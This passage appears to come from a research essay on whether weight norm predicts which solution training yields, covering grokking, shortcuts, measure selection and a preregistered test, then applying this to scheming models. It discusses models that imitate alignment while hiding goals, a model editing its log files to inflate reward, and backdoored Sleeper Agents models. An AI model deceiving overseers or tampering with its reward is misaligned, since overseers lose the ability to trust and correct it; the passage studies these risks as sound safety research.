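Newer experiments intervene on the norm directly. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, networks grokked at every fixed norm, but raising that norm by 10% of its usual value at grokking roughly doubled the time they took to grok modular addition. An experiment that ends too soon can therefore make a large norm seem to prevent generalisation when it only delays it. Rescaling the weights once changed the time by no more than about 15%, because training soon restored the usual norm. Layer normalisation altered the effect. Together, these results are good evidence that the norm can affect when networks grok.

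However, norm is not the best predictor of that timing. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compared seven predictors of the delay before grokking. The best one, based on how evenly strength is spread over different directions inside the network, explained about 51% of the variation. None of the others, including the norm, explained more than 38%. The paper also found moments in training at which networks had almost the same norm but very different test accuracy.

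How well norm predicts generalisation in image classifiers varies greatly between settings. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) combined norm with sharpness (how quickly the loss rises around a solution). For one network trained with SGD, the two together explained 95% of the variation in generalisation. With a different measure of sharpness, the share ranged from 1% to 81% across four settings. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) adds that norm-based theoretical limits on error can even be better for networks that generalise worse.

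Weight decay may also change the outcome through effects other than the smaller norm, as D'Angelo and colleagues argue. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) found that weight decay slows the rise in the curvature of the loss during training. In convolutional networks it also damped the oscillations that high curvature causes, while in plain networks strong decay kept the curvature well below the usual limit for the step size. If a network learns a different rule with weight decay on, researchers therefore need a control that reproduces these effects without the penalty. D'Angelo and colleagues' run with a matched effective learning rate is a partial example.

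### From image backgrounds to goals

Most of the shortcuts in these measurements are cues in the input, and scheming differs from them in ways that affect the norm. A classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them may have a smaller weight norm because it doesn't have to detect the cow itself. A scheming model still has to represent what its designers want in order to imitate an aligned model. In Hubinger's argument, it also makes no errors in training, so it doesn't need extra norm to memorise exceptions.

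How a goal affects behaviour also depends on what the model believes. On Mallen and Shlegeris's account, a motivation makes a model favour actions it expects to bring about a certain result. Suppose a model wants its log files to show a high reward. While it cannot edit the files, it has to earn the reward by passing its tests. Once it can edit them, the same goal leads it to do that instead. As a model becomes more capable, the answer to which of two goals earns more reward can therefore change, and an earlier comparison of their norms may no longer apply.

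The narrow medical model looks more relevant, because it had to behave differently on different subjects and this seemed to need a larger norm. A schemer also behaves differently depending on whether it sees an opportunity to act against its designers. Belrose and Pope argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, which should count against a model that turns against its designers at a subtle sign of opportunity. Carlsmith questions this kind of argument, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both situations.

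How well the medical result applies therefore depends on how the model produces the two behaviours. It is a better guide if the model has learned a fixed rule to behave well unless certain signs appear. A model that reasons from one goal each time may not need a gate like the medical model's, although the reasoning also adds to the weight norm.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that trained networks have a separate part that stores a goal. On their view, saying that a model has a goal is a way of summarising its behaviour. If they are right, a goal has no norm of its own, and we can only compare the norms of whole networks that behave in certain ways.

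The most direct evidence about hidden behaviour comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to have it. Hubinger cites the Sleeper Agents experiments, in which he and his colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Further training removed this behaviour from small models but not from large ones. A commenter objected that the researchers had instilled the behaviour themselves, so its survival does not show that ordinary training would create it. Hubinger agreed that the results were not definitive.

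### Choosing a measure before seeing the outcome

Researchers who know which solution training produced can usually find some measure that favours it, because they have many to choose from, including the total norm, the norm of the last layer, the distance from the starting weights, the largest single weight and the rank. Suppose that 20 measures are unrelated to the outcome and that each has an independent, even chance of ranking any pair of solutions correctly. The chance that at least one of them ranks all five known pairs correctly is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%, yet that measure would do no better than chance on new pairs.

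Choosing a measure after seeing the result can seem reasonable. In the AdamW reversal, the L2 norm gives the wrong prediction and the largest single weight gives the right one. Theory supports the change of measure, but only new cases can show how widely it holds. Varma and colleagues tested their own account more strongly by predicting ungrokking before they looked for it.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) proposes judging explanations of a model by whether they predict its behaviour on unseen inputs. Across many models, certain attention patterns predicted whether a model would follow a hierarchical rule on new inputs, even though interventions suggested that the patterns suppressed the rule. Weight norm could likewise predict an outcome without causing it. Such a correlation would be enough to choose between trained models, but not to decide how much weight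 decay to use.

A useful measure also has to rank solutions consistently. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) proves that some similarity measures can give a better score to a network that has changed more, so they are unsuitable for ranking. Raw weight norm is also unreliable unless researchers correct for rescaling. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) assesses norm and margin measures on both ordinary and shifted test data. The shifted data matter because an intended and a shortcut solution may differ only there.

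### A prediction registered in advance

For ordinary shortcuts, researchers could publish a plan like this before training any of the networks that will test it.

1. **Cases:** 20 new pairs of intended and shortcut solutions, with inputs on which the two rules disagree.
2. **Measure:** the smallest norm of each solution over 50 runs, after rebalancing the units, at a training loss of 0.10.
3. **Prediction:** the solution that most ordinary training runs will reach in each pair, with a stated optimiser, strength of weight decay and number of steps.
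4. **Control:** the same runs without weight decay, at a matched effective learning rate.
5. **Rival predictions:** the solution that a network learns faster when only one rule is available, and the solution that reaches the lower training loss.

If weight norm correctly predicted which solution training would produce in 16 of the 20 pairs, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since guessing does this well only about 0.6% of the time. But if learning speed predicted correctly in 17, norm might add no information beyond speed. The plan should therefore include many pairs for which norm and speed give opposite predictions.

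A test about goals could begin with one component of scheming, as Carlsmith recommends, because a complete schemer would try to hide its goal. One necessary component is a goal that extends beyond the current training episode. Researchers could train agents to collect coins in a game where no action affects later episodes, so agents that want coins only in the current episode would earn the same reward as agents that want coins in every episode. To produce both kinds of agent, they would add choices between coins now and coins later, rewarding some agents for choosing coins now and others for choosing coins later. They would then remove those choices, continue training briefly, and compare the agents' weight norms at equal reward.

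Before training new agents without any such choices, the researchers would publish which goal they expect the agents to learn and how often. The test would offer each new agent one coin now or three in the next episode. The agents should know nothing about their training, so that they have no reason to disguise their preference. If the long-term goal needed the smaller norm, the researchers might predict that 70% of agents trained with weight decay will wait for the three coins, compared with 50% of those trained without it. They would state in advance that a difference below 10 percentage points counts against the prediction.
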